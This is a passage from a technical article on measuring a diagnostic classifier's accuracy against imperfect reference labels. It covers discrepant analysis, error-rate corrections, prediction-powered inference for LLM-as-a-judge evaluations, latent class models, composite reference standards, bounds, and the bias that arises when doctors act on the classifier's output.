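The revised figure can also be further from the truth than the original. In the FDA's example of 220 subjects, the new test had a positive agreement of 90.9% and a true sensitivity of 86.3%. Recalculating after adjudicators settled the nine disagreements would give 45/46, or 97.8%, with the six patients whom both methods missed still counted as healthy.

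Discrepant analysis was widely used in the 1990s to evaluate DNA-amplification tests for chlamydia. Hadgu (1996) criticised it in a *Lancet* paper, *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*. Researchers then disputed whether the method's upward bias roughly offset the downward bias from an imperfect comparator. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that either the original or the revised estimate could be closer to the truth, depending on the circumstances, but an investigator cannot tell from this conclusion which estimate to trust.

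The FDA's 2007 guidance rejects the revised figures. It says unbiased estimates require adjudicating with a reference standard and reviewing at least some of the cases on which the two methods agree. A systematic review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, also reports that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended.

The practice still persists. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 discrepant results, left 34 of them unresolved, and reported that positive agreement "improved" to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* investigated its discrepancies but did not use the findings to recalculate performance. The second approach is better because the reasons for disagreements can be useful even when they cannot correct the estimate.

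*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, the 2019 study from Thailand, accepted grades without further review when the algorithm and a regional grader agreed. It shows how much these unreviewed agreements can affect estimates of accuracy. With the agreed grades accepted, the algorithm's sensitivity for moderate or worse disease was 96.8% and its specificity was 95.6%.

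The researchers also had retina specialists review a random 5% of the agreed images: 75 that both had graded as moderate or worse and 1,175 that both had graded as milder. The specialists accepted 96.2% of the shared grades. Extrapolating from this sample to all the agreed images lowered the algorithm's estimated sensitivity to 86.2% and its estimated specificity to 93.4%. The regional graders' estimated sensitivity fell from 73.4% to 61.1%.

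An error rate of under 4% among the agreed images therefore lowered the algorithm's sensitivity by more than ten points. Some of the fall may reflect a stricter standard, since most of the disputed images were ambiguous and the specialists tended to diagnose disease. The algorithm is now old, so neither set of figures shows how well current software performs. The abstract gives only the higher figures and doesn't mention that the study found a problem with them.

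### Inverting known label error rates

If the hospital knows how often the label is wrong, it can try to correct the estimate without reviewing any more cases. Some positive labels belong to patients with the condition and the rest are false positives:

labelled positive = positives × SeL + negatives × (1 − SpL)

As before, SeL and SpL are the label's sensitivity and specificity. Replacing "negatives" with "all cases − positives" and solving gives:

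positives = [labelled positive − all cases × (1 − SpL)] / (SeL + SpL − 1)

For the invented cohort, this is (1,890 − 1,000) / 0.89, or 1,000, which is correct. Under conditional independence, the label has the same error rates among flagged cases as among all cases, so the formula also works for the flagged cases alone. It gives (770 − 57.5) / 0.89, or about 800 true positives. Dividing this result by the total number of positives cancels the 0.89:

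sensitivity = [flagged and labelled positive − flagged × (1 − SpL)] / [labelled positive − all cases × (1 − SpL)] = 712.5 / 890 = 80%

The label's sensitivity has dropped out, so only its specificity matters here. The equivalent formula for the classifier's specificity depends only on the label's sensitivity:

specificity = [unflagged and labelled negative − unflagged × (1 − SeL)] / [labelled negative − all cases × (1 − SeL)] = 83,705 / 88,110 = 95%

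Sherwin derives the same correction in a longer form and shows that it is equivalent to formulas published by Gart and Buck in 1966 and Staquet and colleagues in 1981. The derivation was motivated by a study of a brain scan for dementia with Lewy bodies. That study's reference standard was a set of clinical criteria with a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 95% in an earlier validation study.

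In Sherwin's first worked example, a test given to 110 patients has an apparent sensitivity and specificity of 76% and 80%. If the reference standard is 90% sensitive and 85% specific, the corrected sensitivity is 91% and the corrected specificity is 86%. If the reference standard is 75% sensitive and 90% specific, Sherwin reports a corrected specificity of 100%, but the correction formula gives 101.5%.

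Impossible values like this arise because the formula subtracts the expected number of false-positive or false-negative labels. When the condition is rare, a slightly wrong assumption about the label can have an enormous effect on the sensitivity estimate:

| Assumed label specificity | Numerator | Denominator | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 770 − 86 = 684 | 1,890 − 1,500 = 390 | 175% |
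| 99.0% | 770 − 57.5 = 712.5 | 1,890 − 1,000 = 890 | 80% |
| 99.5% | 770 − 29 = 741 | 1,890 − 500 = 1,390 | 53% |

The hospital can at least tell that a result of 175% is wrong, but it might believe a result of 53% and withdraw a classifier that works.

To keep the corrected sensitivity between 75% and 85%, the hospital would need to know that the label's specificity is between about 98.94% and 99.06%. Estimating it that precisely would take roughly 100,000 cases known to be free of the condition, about as many as the whole cohort contains. The correction is much more reliable for common conditions. At a prevalence of 20%, the same three assumptions give sensitivities of 82%, 80% and 78%.

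The correction also fails if the errors are not independent, even when the hospital knows the error rates exactly. The label that misses only patients whom the classifier also misses has a specificity of 100%, so the formula subtracts nothing and the sensitivity estimate stays at 88.9%. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* covers a correction method that gives upper and lower bounds instead of a single value, which better reflects what error rates alone can establish.

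### Estimating prevalence with labels and reviews

Dividing the formula for the number of positives by the number of cases gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978:

prevalence = (share labelled positive + SpL − 1) / (SeL + SpL − 1)

For the invented cohort, this is (1.89% + 99% − 100%) / 89%, or 1%. The classifier's output does not enter the formula, so its errors cannot affect the result. But the estimate depends heavily on the label's assumed specificity. A specificity of 98.5% would give a prevalence of 0.44%, and 99.5% would give 1.55%.

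The denominator is Youden's J, a measure of label quality that is 1 for a perfect label and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Any error in the numerator is divided by J, so a poor label magnifies it.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need the label's error rates. Experts review a random sample, and the investigators subtract the label's average error in that sample from its average in the remaining cases. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it as a difference estimator:

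prevalence = average label in unreviewed cases − average of (label − true status) in reviewed cases

The label and the true status are each coded 1 for positive and 0 for negative. In the invented cohort, the label is positive in 1.89% of cases. False positives make up 0.99% of all cases and false negatives 0.10%, so the average error (label minus true status) is 0.89 percentage points. Subtracting this error from 1.89% gives the correct prevalence of 1%. If the reviewed cases are a random sample, the estimate is correct on average, however inaccurate the label is.

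A tuned version, called PPI++, adjusts how much weight the labels get:

prevalence = average true status in reviewed cases + λ × (average label in unreviewed cases − average label in reviewed cases)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original difference estimator. The best value depends on how closely the label tracks the truth. For the invented cohort it is about 0.48, assuming that the experts review only a small part of the cohort. The variances then compare as follows:

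| Method | Variance compared with using the reviewed cases alone |
|---|---|
| Reviewed cases alone | 1.00 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from the same reviews | 1.36 |
| Difference estimator (λ = 1) | 1.09 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.48) | 0.58 |

Two of the three methods for using the labels are worse than ignoring them. The label is wrong in 1.09% of cases, while only 1% of cases have the condition, so estimating the average error is slightly harder than estimating prevalence directly. Chen and colleagues proved that PPI++ with the best λ has a lower variance than the original difference estimator in large samples, and that the difference estimator has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the label is perfect.

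### Language models as labellers

Much of the recent work on these estimators concerns language models that mark other models' answers as correct or incorrect ("LLM-as-a-judge"). The statistical problem is the same as for a language model that labels radiology reports. In both cases, the model can label every item, but people can check only a few.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which corrects a raw score for the judge's error rates. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, a model that is right half the time gets a raw score of 60%, which the estimator corrects to 50%. The paper's confidence interval allows for uncertainty in both the raw score and the judge's error rates. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 human-checked ones, the 95% interval contained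 the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

They also asked when it would be better to ignore the judge and estimate accuracy directly from the human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected estimate has the lower variance only when both rates exceed about 85% and accuracy is not too close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

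Chen and colleagues compared the estimators on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the human votes for calibration. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide for Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 for the original difference estimator and 27 to 30 for PPI++. PPI++ did best, but the 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration set alone would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges' labels seem to have added little or nothing.

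Rogan-Gladen does have one advantage. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration and test sets, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not change, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. A hospital whose reviewed cases come from an enriched archive might therefore prefer Rogan-Gladen. But an archive may also contain easier positives or harder negatives than the clinic does, which would change the label's error rates and bias Rogan-Gladen too.

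A similar assumption would let evaluators save effort by measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model it marks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. Two judges marked the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate. These were the estimates of its lead:

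| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 points | −6.6 points |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

The shared calibration reversed the comparison and gave a larger error than the raw scores. Its 95% intervals excluded zero, so an evaluator would have been confident in the wrong conclusion. With separate calibration, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the correct direction but overestimated the lead, and with Mistral Large as the judge, its interval did not contain the true value.

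The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. When J is 0.1, an error of one point in the assumed specificity can move a Rogan-Gladen estimate by up to ten points.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, and treating a large difference as a warning. A small difference does not prove that shared calibration is safe. On mathematics questions, the models' true accuracies were almost identical and the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges, but shared calibration still put Gemma behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero. Checking J also requires human labels for each model, which offsets some of the labelling that shared calibration saves.

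A hospital could make the same mistake by measuring a report-reading model's error rates at one site and reusing them at another, where radiologists word their reports differently. Reusing them after a classifier update is also risky, because the new classifier may share more of the report-reading model's errors even if that model's overall error rates haven't changed.

Even when the hospital doesn't reuse a small calibration set, the error rates estimated from it can be implausible by chance. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and an LLM judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a range based on the human labels. This adds some bias but makes the estimate more stable. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when they also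 grouped answers by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

### From a rate of correct answers to sensitivity

All of these papers estimate a single rate, such as the share of answers that are correct or the share of comparisons that a model wins. The nearest equivalents for a diagnostic classifier are prevalence and overall accuracy. Sensitivity is a ratio of two rates: the share of cases that are flagged and have the condition, divided by the share that have the condition. The hospital can apply the difference estimator to each and then divide:

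sensitivity = [share flagged and labelled positive − average of flag × (label − true status)] / [share labelled positive − average of (label − true status)]

Here "flag" is 1 for flagged cases and 0 for others, and both averages come from the reviewed cases. Among the flagged cases in the invented cohort, the label has 50 false positives and 80 false negatives, a net error of −0.03% of the cohort. The numerator is therefore 0.77% + 0.03%, or 0.80%. The denominator is 1.89% − 0.89%, or 1.00%, so sensitivity is 80%. The calculation does not assume that the classifier's errors are independent of the label's.

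The reviewed sample also needs enough positives. The papers on language models mostly deal with rates far from 0% and 100%, where a few hundred random reviews include plenty of both outcomes. In the invented cohort, the same number would include only a handful of positives, so the hospital should sample some cells more heavily than others and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

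With a yes-or-no label, this leads back to the four-cell design. Chen and colleagues' most efficient estimator then takes the share of reviewed cases with each label that are truly positive and applies it to all cases with that label. Doing this separately for flagged and unflagged cases is the calculation that Hawkins and colleagues described in 1999. The newer methods can improve on it when the language model gives a probability instead of a yes or no, because investigators can then review more of the both-negative cases whose labels are uncertain.

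The confidence interval must also account for related errors in the numerator and denominator, which come from the same reviews. Fiedler does this with the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the reviewed cases at random and recalculates the estimate each time. But if the reviewers found no positives in the both-negative cell, the redrawn samples will have none there either, and the interval will be calculated as if that cell contained no misses. The hospital then needs to calculate an exact upper limit for that cell, as in the table of both-negative reviews above, and use it to calculate the lower limit for sensitivity.

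## Estimating accuracy when no gold standard exists

Some conditions have no test that shows definitively who has them, even in a small sample. For example, ventilated patients who cannot communicate cannot say whether they are short of breath. In a 1988 review, Walter and Irwig noted that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard.

A hospital with several imperfect tests can try to estimate their accuracy from how often they agree. In latent class analysis, statisticians treat each patient's true status as an unobserved ("latent") variable and look for the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities that best reproduce the observed pattern of results.

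### Two tests in two populations

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests can be enough if two populations have taken both. There are six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the prevalence in each population. Each population also supplies a table of four counts, three of which are free to vary once the total is fixed, so there are six independent counts. The method makes three assumptions:

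- The tests' errors are conditionally independent.
- Each test is equally accurate in both populations.
- Prevalence differs between the populations.

Suppose a clinic with 20% prevalence also uses the invented classifier and the language-model label, and both are as accurate there as in the original cohort. Nobody knows any patient's true status, so these are the only data:

| | Cohort | Clinic |
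|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5.75% | 20.00% |
| Labelled positive | 1.89% | 18.80% |
| Both | 0.77% | 14.44% |

All three shares change in a straight line as prevalence rises. One step from the cohort to the clinic adds 14.25 points to the first share, 16.91 to the second and 13.67 to the third. By extending this line, analysts can find the points at which everyone would have the same true status. At those points, conditional independence makes the share positive on both tests equal to the product of the other two shares:

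(5.75% + 14.25% × t) × (1.89% + 16.91% × t) = 0.77% + 13.67% × t

Here t is the number of steps from the cohort. The equation is quadratic, so it has two solutions:

| t | Flagged | Labelled positive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.21 | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| −0.053 | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |

In the first row everyone has the condition, so the shares are the two sensitivities. In the second nobody does, so they are the false-positive rates, and the specificities are 95% and 99%. The cohort lies 1% of the way from the second point to the first and the clinic 20% of the way, which gives the prevalences. All six values are correct. (The counts fit equally well if the sick and the healthy swap places, but then both tests would be worse than chance.)

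Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using data from 555 people in a US school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. They estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients with culture-proven tuberculosis, the tests actually missed 3.0% and 3.3% respectively. The estimates were close, but these patients came from the sanatorium study, so the comparison provides little evidence about the tests' accuracy in schools.

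### When accuracy or prevalence does not fit the assumptions

Populations with different prevalences often have different case mixes too. In the referral clinic described earlier, the invented classifier had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 83%, and prevalence was 10%. If analysts combined that clinic with the original cohort and assumed equal accuracy, they would get these results:

| | True value | Estimate |
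|---|---|---|
| Classifier's sensitivity | 80% in the cohort, 92% in the clinic | 93% |
| Classifier's specificity | 95% in the cohort, 83% in the clinic | 96% |
| Label's sensitivity | 90% | 39% |
| Prevalence in the cohort | 1% | 2% |
| Prevalence in the clinic | 10% | 23% |

The classifier appears more accurate than it is in either population, and the label appears very inaccurate. The estimates still reproduce all the counts exactly, because six unknowns can usually be adjusted to fit six counts. A third population would provide a partial check, since its three shares, plotted as a point, should lie on the straight line through the points for the first two populations.

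Even if the assumptions hold, the method needs a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, on a test for tuberculosis in cattle, calculated that 50,000 samples from two populations with dissimilar prevalences would estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 percentage points. Small samples can leave some error rates almost unknown. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes an application to 411 burglary and car-theft trials in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict. The estimated chance that a judge would convict an innocent defendant was 0%, with a standard error of 40 percentage points.

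### A classifier and a reader of the same image

Independence is doubtful even in Hui and Walter's example, because both skin tests depend on the body's reaction to tuberculin. It is also doubtful for a classifier and a radiologist who read the same scan.

In the invented cohort and the 20% clinic, the classifier misses 20% of patients with the condition and the label misses 10%. If these errors were independent, both would miss 2%. Suppose that both actually miss 7%, because the radiologist who wrote the report had only the same scan to look at. The Hui–Walter method would then estimate the classifier's sensitivity as 85.6% instead of 80%, and the label's as 96.7% instead of 90%. When the only shared errors are misses, the result follows a simple formula:

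estimated sensitivity = true sensitivity + c₁ / (SeL + SpL − 1)

As before, c₁ is the excess of shared misses, here 7% − 2% = 5%. Shared false positives inflate the estimated specificity in the same way. When shared errors are the only problem, the Hui–Walter method always overestimates the classifier's accuracy, unlike a direct comparison with the label.

The mistake is larger for tests used together. From the two inflated sensitivities, a hospital would calculate that only 0.5% of patients with the condition are missed by both the classifier and the radiologist, when the true figure is 7%. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026) notes that assuming independence is especially problematic when tests are used in combination.

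### Three tests in one population

With three tests, one population is enough. There are eight possible patterns of results, so seven counts are free to vary, and there are seven unknowns. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived formulas for the estimates. Subtil and colleagues give the one for sensitivity in this form:

sensitivity of test 1 = share positive on test 1 + √[(a₁₂ × a₁₃ / a₂₃) × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence]

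Here a₁₂ is the share positive on both tests 1 and 2, minus the share expected if the two results were unrelated. The formula starts with the test's share of positives, which is the sensitivity a useless test would have, and adds more the better the test agrees with the others. Any agreement therefore counts as evidence of accuracy, including agreement from shared mistakes.

Suppose the 20% clinic adds a blood test whose errors are independent of the others', while the classifier and the label still share misses:

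| | True sensitivity | Estimate | True specificity | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 80% | 85.6% | 95% | 95.0% |
| Label | 90% | 96.7% | 99% | 99.0% |
| Blood test | 85% | 85.0% | 95% | 93.6% |

The blood test looks worse than it is because it detects many of the patients the other two tests missed, and the model counts some of those detections as false alarms.

Pepe and Janes also examined three hearing tests in 666 people whose true hearing status was known. The latent class estimates were far too optimistic:

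| Test | True sensitivity | Estimate | True specificity | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 84% | 60% | 87% |
| 2 | 63% | 76% | 64% | 87% |
| 3 | 75% | 90% | 46% | 69% |

The model gave the 207 people who were positive on all three tests a 99% chance of impaired hearing, but only 63% of them had it.

Spencer describes a similar failure outside medicine. Researchers asked 954 university graduates three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a bad grade, then checked the registrar's records. The latent class model estimated that the first question missed 2% of those with a D or an F, but according to the records it missed 26%, presumably because people who had forgotten or concealed a bad grade did so however the question was worded. Spencer's explanation is that the latent class is whatever division of people best accounts for the answers, so it tends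 to match the answers more closely than the truth does.

### Models that allow dependence

Some models relax the independence assumption. In a random-effects model, each patient has an unobserved characteristic, such as disease severity, that makes all the tests more or less likely to be positive. In a finite mixture model, some patients are so clearly sick or healthy that every test classifies them correctly, and errors occur only among the rest.

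With three tests, the data cannot show whether such a model is needed. The estimates in the table fit the clinic's counts perfectly, but so do the true values with shared misses. Four tests supply 15 free counts for nine unknowns, so a poor fit can show that the independence assumption is wrong, but it may not show why. For example, if more patients are negative on every test than the independence model predicts, sensitivity may be low because all the tests miss some of the same sick patients, or the excess may be healthy patients who are unusually easy to classify, which would not imply low sensitivity.

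*A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that choosing the wrong form of dependence between tests can bias the estimates, and that with few tests the usual measures of fit may not distinguish between the models. Subtil and colleagues found that allowing for dependence that did not exist also biased the estimates, sometimes by more than ignoring real dependence.

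Models can give similar estimates and all be wrong. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, simulated five tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic worm infection, in 250 people with a prevalence of 8%. They generated the data from a random-effects model, then fitted that model, a finite mixture model and an independence model. The average error in estimated sensitivity ranged from 40 percentage points too low to 20 too high. The three models tended to give similar results, and even the correct one could produce estimates of prevalence as high as 37.5%. Knowing the true status of 20% of the people reduced the average errors in sensitivity to at most 10 points, and mattered far more than the choice of model.

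### What Bayesian priors add

Allowing for shared misses in the Hui–Walter example creates a seventh unknown, but there are still only six counts. A Bayesian analysis can fill the gap with a prior, which is a probability distribution that expresses what analysts believe about a quantity before seeing the data. In the invented example, any belief about the label's sensitivity determines the classifier's:

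| Assumed sensitivity of the label | Resulting sensitivity of the classifier |
|---|---|
| 85% | 75.8% |
| 90% | 80.0% |
| 95% | 84.2% |

All three rows fit the counts exactly. If clinicians believed that the label's sensitivity was between 85% and 95%, the classifier's sensitivity would be between about 76% and 84%, and collecting more cases of the same kind would not narrow that range. A good prior therefore rests on real evidence, perhaps from an earlier study of the label. If the prior is vague, the software will still produce an estimate, but the classifier's sensitivity remains undetermined.

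Some analysts add an assumption instead. *MetaBayesDTA* (2022) pooled studies of the IQCODE, a questionnaire used to detect dementia. The data could not support the full dependence model, so it assumed that the accuracy of the reference tests did not vary between studies. With this assumption, allowing for dependence lowered the questionnaire's estimated sensitivity to 89% and its estimated specificity to 71%.

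### Critics and defenders of latent class analysis

Pepe and Janes object that latent class analysis estimates accuracy for a disease that nobody has clinically defined, that its assumptions are not fully testable, and that users cannot easily see how the estimates arise from the data. In their 2005 working paper, they caution strongly against using the method with only three tests. In the milder journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they conclude by asking analysts to justify their assumptions about dependence with a clear clinical definition of the disease and biological knowledge of how the tests work.

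Defenders of latent class models reply that the usual alternative, treating a test as error-free or its accuracy as known, is also a model, and often a worse one. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* finds little scientific justification for such assumptions when nobody has established them in the population being studied. The World Organisation for Animal Health recommends latent class models for validating tests, according to *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, a paper on a bacterium that infects pigs. The paper also warns that the estimates depend on the choice of model.

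The invented cohort supports the defenders on this point. With the shared misses, the true sensitivity is 80%. The Hui–Walter estimate is 85.6%, while comparing the classifier directly with the label gives 43%. But the critics have the better argument about classifiers that read images, because the other available tests are often readings of the same image. Latent class analysis is most convincing when at least one test works by a different mechanism and researchers have checked the method against known diagnoses in similar patients.

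### Composite reference standards

A hospital can build a composite reference standard from imperfect tests in two simple ways. Under the "either positive" rule, a patient counts as having the condition if at least one test is positive. Under the "both positive" rule, two tests must agree. If all the errors are independent, combining the label with the blood test gives these results for the invented classifier:

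| Reference | Its sensitivity | Its specificity | Classifier's apparent sensitivity at 1% prevalence | At 20% prevalence | Classifier's apparent specificity at 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 90% | 99% | 40.7% | 76.8% | 93.2% |
| Either positive | 98.5% | 94.1% | 15.7% | 65.4% | 94.7% |
| Both positive | 76.5% | 99.95% | 75.4% | 79.8% | 90.8% |

The either-positive rule finds almost every patient with the condition but also includes the false positives of both tests, which is a serious problem when the condition is rare. The both-positive rule removes most false positives but misses more patients with the condition, so it lowers the classifier's apparent specificity when the condition is common.

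Adding tests can make either problem worse. If the hospital added another test as accurate as the blood test and counted a patient as positive when any test was positive, the classifier's apparent sensitivity at 1% prevalence would fall from 15.7% to 11.5%. If it required all three tests to be positive, apparent specificity at 20% prevalence would fall from 90.8% to 89.0%. *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) concludes that an either-positive composite is guaranteed to improve on a single imperfect test only if every component has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are independent of those of the test under evaluation.

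The either-positive rule has one advantage when the classifier and the label miss the same patients, because an independent blood test with 85% sensitivity would catch 85% of them. Composites are also easy to explain, but Dendukuri (2018) argues in *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* that they make poor use of the data, and recommends latent class models that account for dependence.

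Gutierrez and Papa (2026), in *Ensemble-based label adjudication (EBLA)*, trained five machine-learning models on cases where two imperfect measures agreed, then had the models vote on cases where the measures disagreed. In a breast cancer dataset with 15% of each set of labels reversed at random, this raised measured accuracy from 85% to 97%, but errors introduced this way are independent by design. With real data on breathlessness in ventilated patients, measured accuracy rose from 81% to 86%, and there was no way to check whether the new figure was closer to the truth. As in discrepant analysis, the method does not re-examine cases where the measures agree, so measured accuracy can only stay the same or rise. Gutierrez and Papa offer the method as a sensitivity analysis, not a replacement for the main result.

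### Bounds over plausible label errors

A hospital can calculate every sensitivity compatible with its data without assuming how the classifier's errors are related to the reference test's. In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2022) derived the narrowest possible bounds on sensitivity when the reference test's error rates are known exactly or within a range.

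Suppose the clinic with 20% prevalence has 10,000 patients, and the classifier's misses overlap with the label's as before. Then 1,544 patients are both flagged and labelled positive. Given the label's error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula implies that 2,000 patients have the condition, so the label misses 200 of them and wrongly marks 80 patients without the condition as positive.

- **Lowest sensitivity.** All 80 false positives are among the 1,544, and the classifier flags none of the 200 patients whom the label missed. This gives (1,544 − 80) / 2,000, or 73.2%.
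- **Highest sensitivity.** None of the 80 is among the 1,544, and the classifier flags all 200. This gives (1,544 + 200) / 2,000, or 87.2%.

Obradović also considers a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference test misses a patient, the other test is more likely than not to miss that patient too. This is plausible for two readings of the same image. In the example, the classifier would then flag at most 100 of the 200.

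| Assumptions | Sensitivity (true value 80%) |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, with the Hui–Walter method | 85.6% |
| Label's error rates known | 73.2% to 87.2% |
| The same, plus a tendency to wrongly agree on misses | 73.2% to 82.2% |
| Label's sensitivity 85% to 95% and specificity 98.5% to 99.5% | 68.8% to 89.5% |

These ranges do not include sampling error, for which Obradović provides a separate method.

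Bounds on a test's accuracy can change whether it appears to meet a regulatory requirement. A COVID-19 antigen test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections when its manufacturer compared it with PCR, a laboratory test for the virus's genetic material. Assuming that PCR misses 10% of infections and has no false positives, Obradović estimates that the antigen test missed between 20% and 23.9%. By this estimate, its sensitivity was at or below the 80% that US regulators had initially required.

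For rare conditions, the bounds may be too wide to help. In the invented cohort with 1% prevalence, sensitivity could be anywhere from 0% to 92%. The lower bound is 0% because the label's 990 false positives could account for all of the roughly 820 cases that are both flagged and labelled positive. The hospital also needs the label's error rates. Obradović suggests getting them from laboratory performance, autopsies and patients' responses to treatment, but each of these may involve its own assumptions.

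### Choosing a method

1. **Check that a gold standard is really out of reach.** Even a small random sample of true diagnoses is likely to be worth more than a better model. If experts can only re-read the same image, their consensus is another imperfect test.
2. **Define the condition clinically.** Otherwise, nobody can say what the latent class represents.
3. **Look for a test that works differently.** For an image classifier, this might be a blood test or the patient's later course. If every available test relies on the same image, go to step 6.
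4. **Calculate bounds.** Ask clinicians for a plausible range of label error rates before they see the results. If the hospital would make the same decision at both ends of the resulting range, it needs no further modelling.
5. **Fit several latent class models if the bounds are too wide.** Include one that assumes independence and at least one that allows shared errors, and vary the priors. When using the Hui–Walter method, choose populations with different prevalences but similar case mixes. If plausible models lead to different decisions, do not pick the one that fits best.
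6. **Otherwise, report agreement alone.** Give the positive and negative percent agreement and name the comparator.

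## Repeating the estimate while the classifier influences care

A hospital will usually want to repeat its accuracy estimate every few months. By then, doctors have been acting on the classifier's output, and their actions affect the labels. The table shows some possible effects in the invented cohort. The classifier's true sensitivity is 80% and its true PPV is 13.9% in every row.

| What doctors do | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent PPV |
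|---|---|---|
| Ignore the output and label every case correctly | 80.0% | 13.9% |
| Leave half of the 200 missed cases out of their reports | 88.9% | 13.9% |
| Treat flagged patients and prevent half of their outcomes | 66.7% | 7.0% |
| Diagnose 90% of flagged positives but only 50% of unflagged ones | 87.8% | 12.5% |

### Readers who see the output

Suppose that radiologists working alone would find all 1,000 positives. When they see that the classifier has not flagged a scan, they may look less carefully or dismiss a faint finding. If they therefore miss half of the 200 positives that the classifier missed, their reports will contain 900 positives. The classifier's apparent sensitivity will rise from 80% to 88.9% (800/900), although the classifier is no better and the radiologists are missing 100 more patients.

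Readers may also accept false alarms. If they reported disease in a tenth of the 4,950 false alarms as well, apparent sensitivity would rise to 92.8% and apparent PPV to 22.5%.

This error is called incorporation bias because the reference standard incorporates the result of the test being evaluated. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared an FDA-cleared nodule detector with the reports on 650 scans. All the radiologists who wrote the reports could see the detector's output, so the reports were not an independent check.

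The detector and the report agreed fully on only 104 scans (16%). An experienced radiologist reviewed the other 546, with access to both the detector's output and the report, and sided with the report in all but two. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues acknowledge that incorporation bias could have raised the agreement, but infer from the low figure that many radiologists did not rely on the detector. That inference is plausible, but nobody re-read the 104 scans, so the detector and the report may both be wrong on some of them.

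The 84% disagreement counts any difference in the number, size or location of nodules, so it is also not an error rate for patients with important nodules. Two of the published examples of missed "actionable" nodules measured 4 mm and 2 mm, although the definition generally required at least 6 mm.

### Treatment that prevents the outcome

Treatment can change a label based on what happens to the patient later, but not one based on whether an earlier scan showed a bleed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a program that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a correct warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, which keep the patient's blood pressure from falling dangerously low, and the warning then counts as a false alarm.

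Suppose the condition in the invented cohort is an event that 1,000 patients would have without treatment. If treatment prevents half of the 800 events among flagged patients, 400 flagged and 200 unflagged patients still have the event. Apparent sensitivity is then 400/600, or 66.7%, and PPV halves to 400/5,750, or 7.0%. If treatment prevented 90% of the events among flagged patients, apparent sensitivity would fall to 28.6%. The classifier therefore appears less accurate as the treatment that follows its warnings prevents more events.

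Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect using a published model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients. They changed the records as if doctors had treated more of the flagged patients and prevented some of their events. The model stayed the same, but its area under the curve fell as treatment became more frequent and effective, from 0.86 to 0.24 in the extreme case where doctors treated nearly every flagged patient and nearly every treatment worked. It fell below 0.5, the value for guessing, because most of the remaining events were in patients with low scores.

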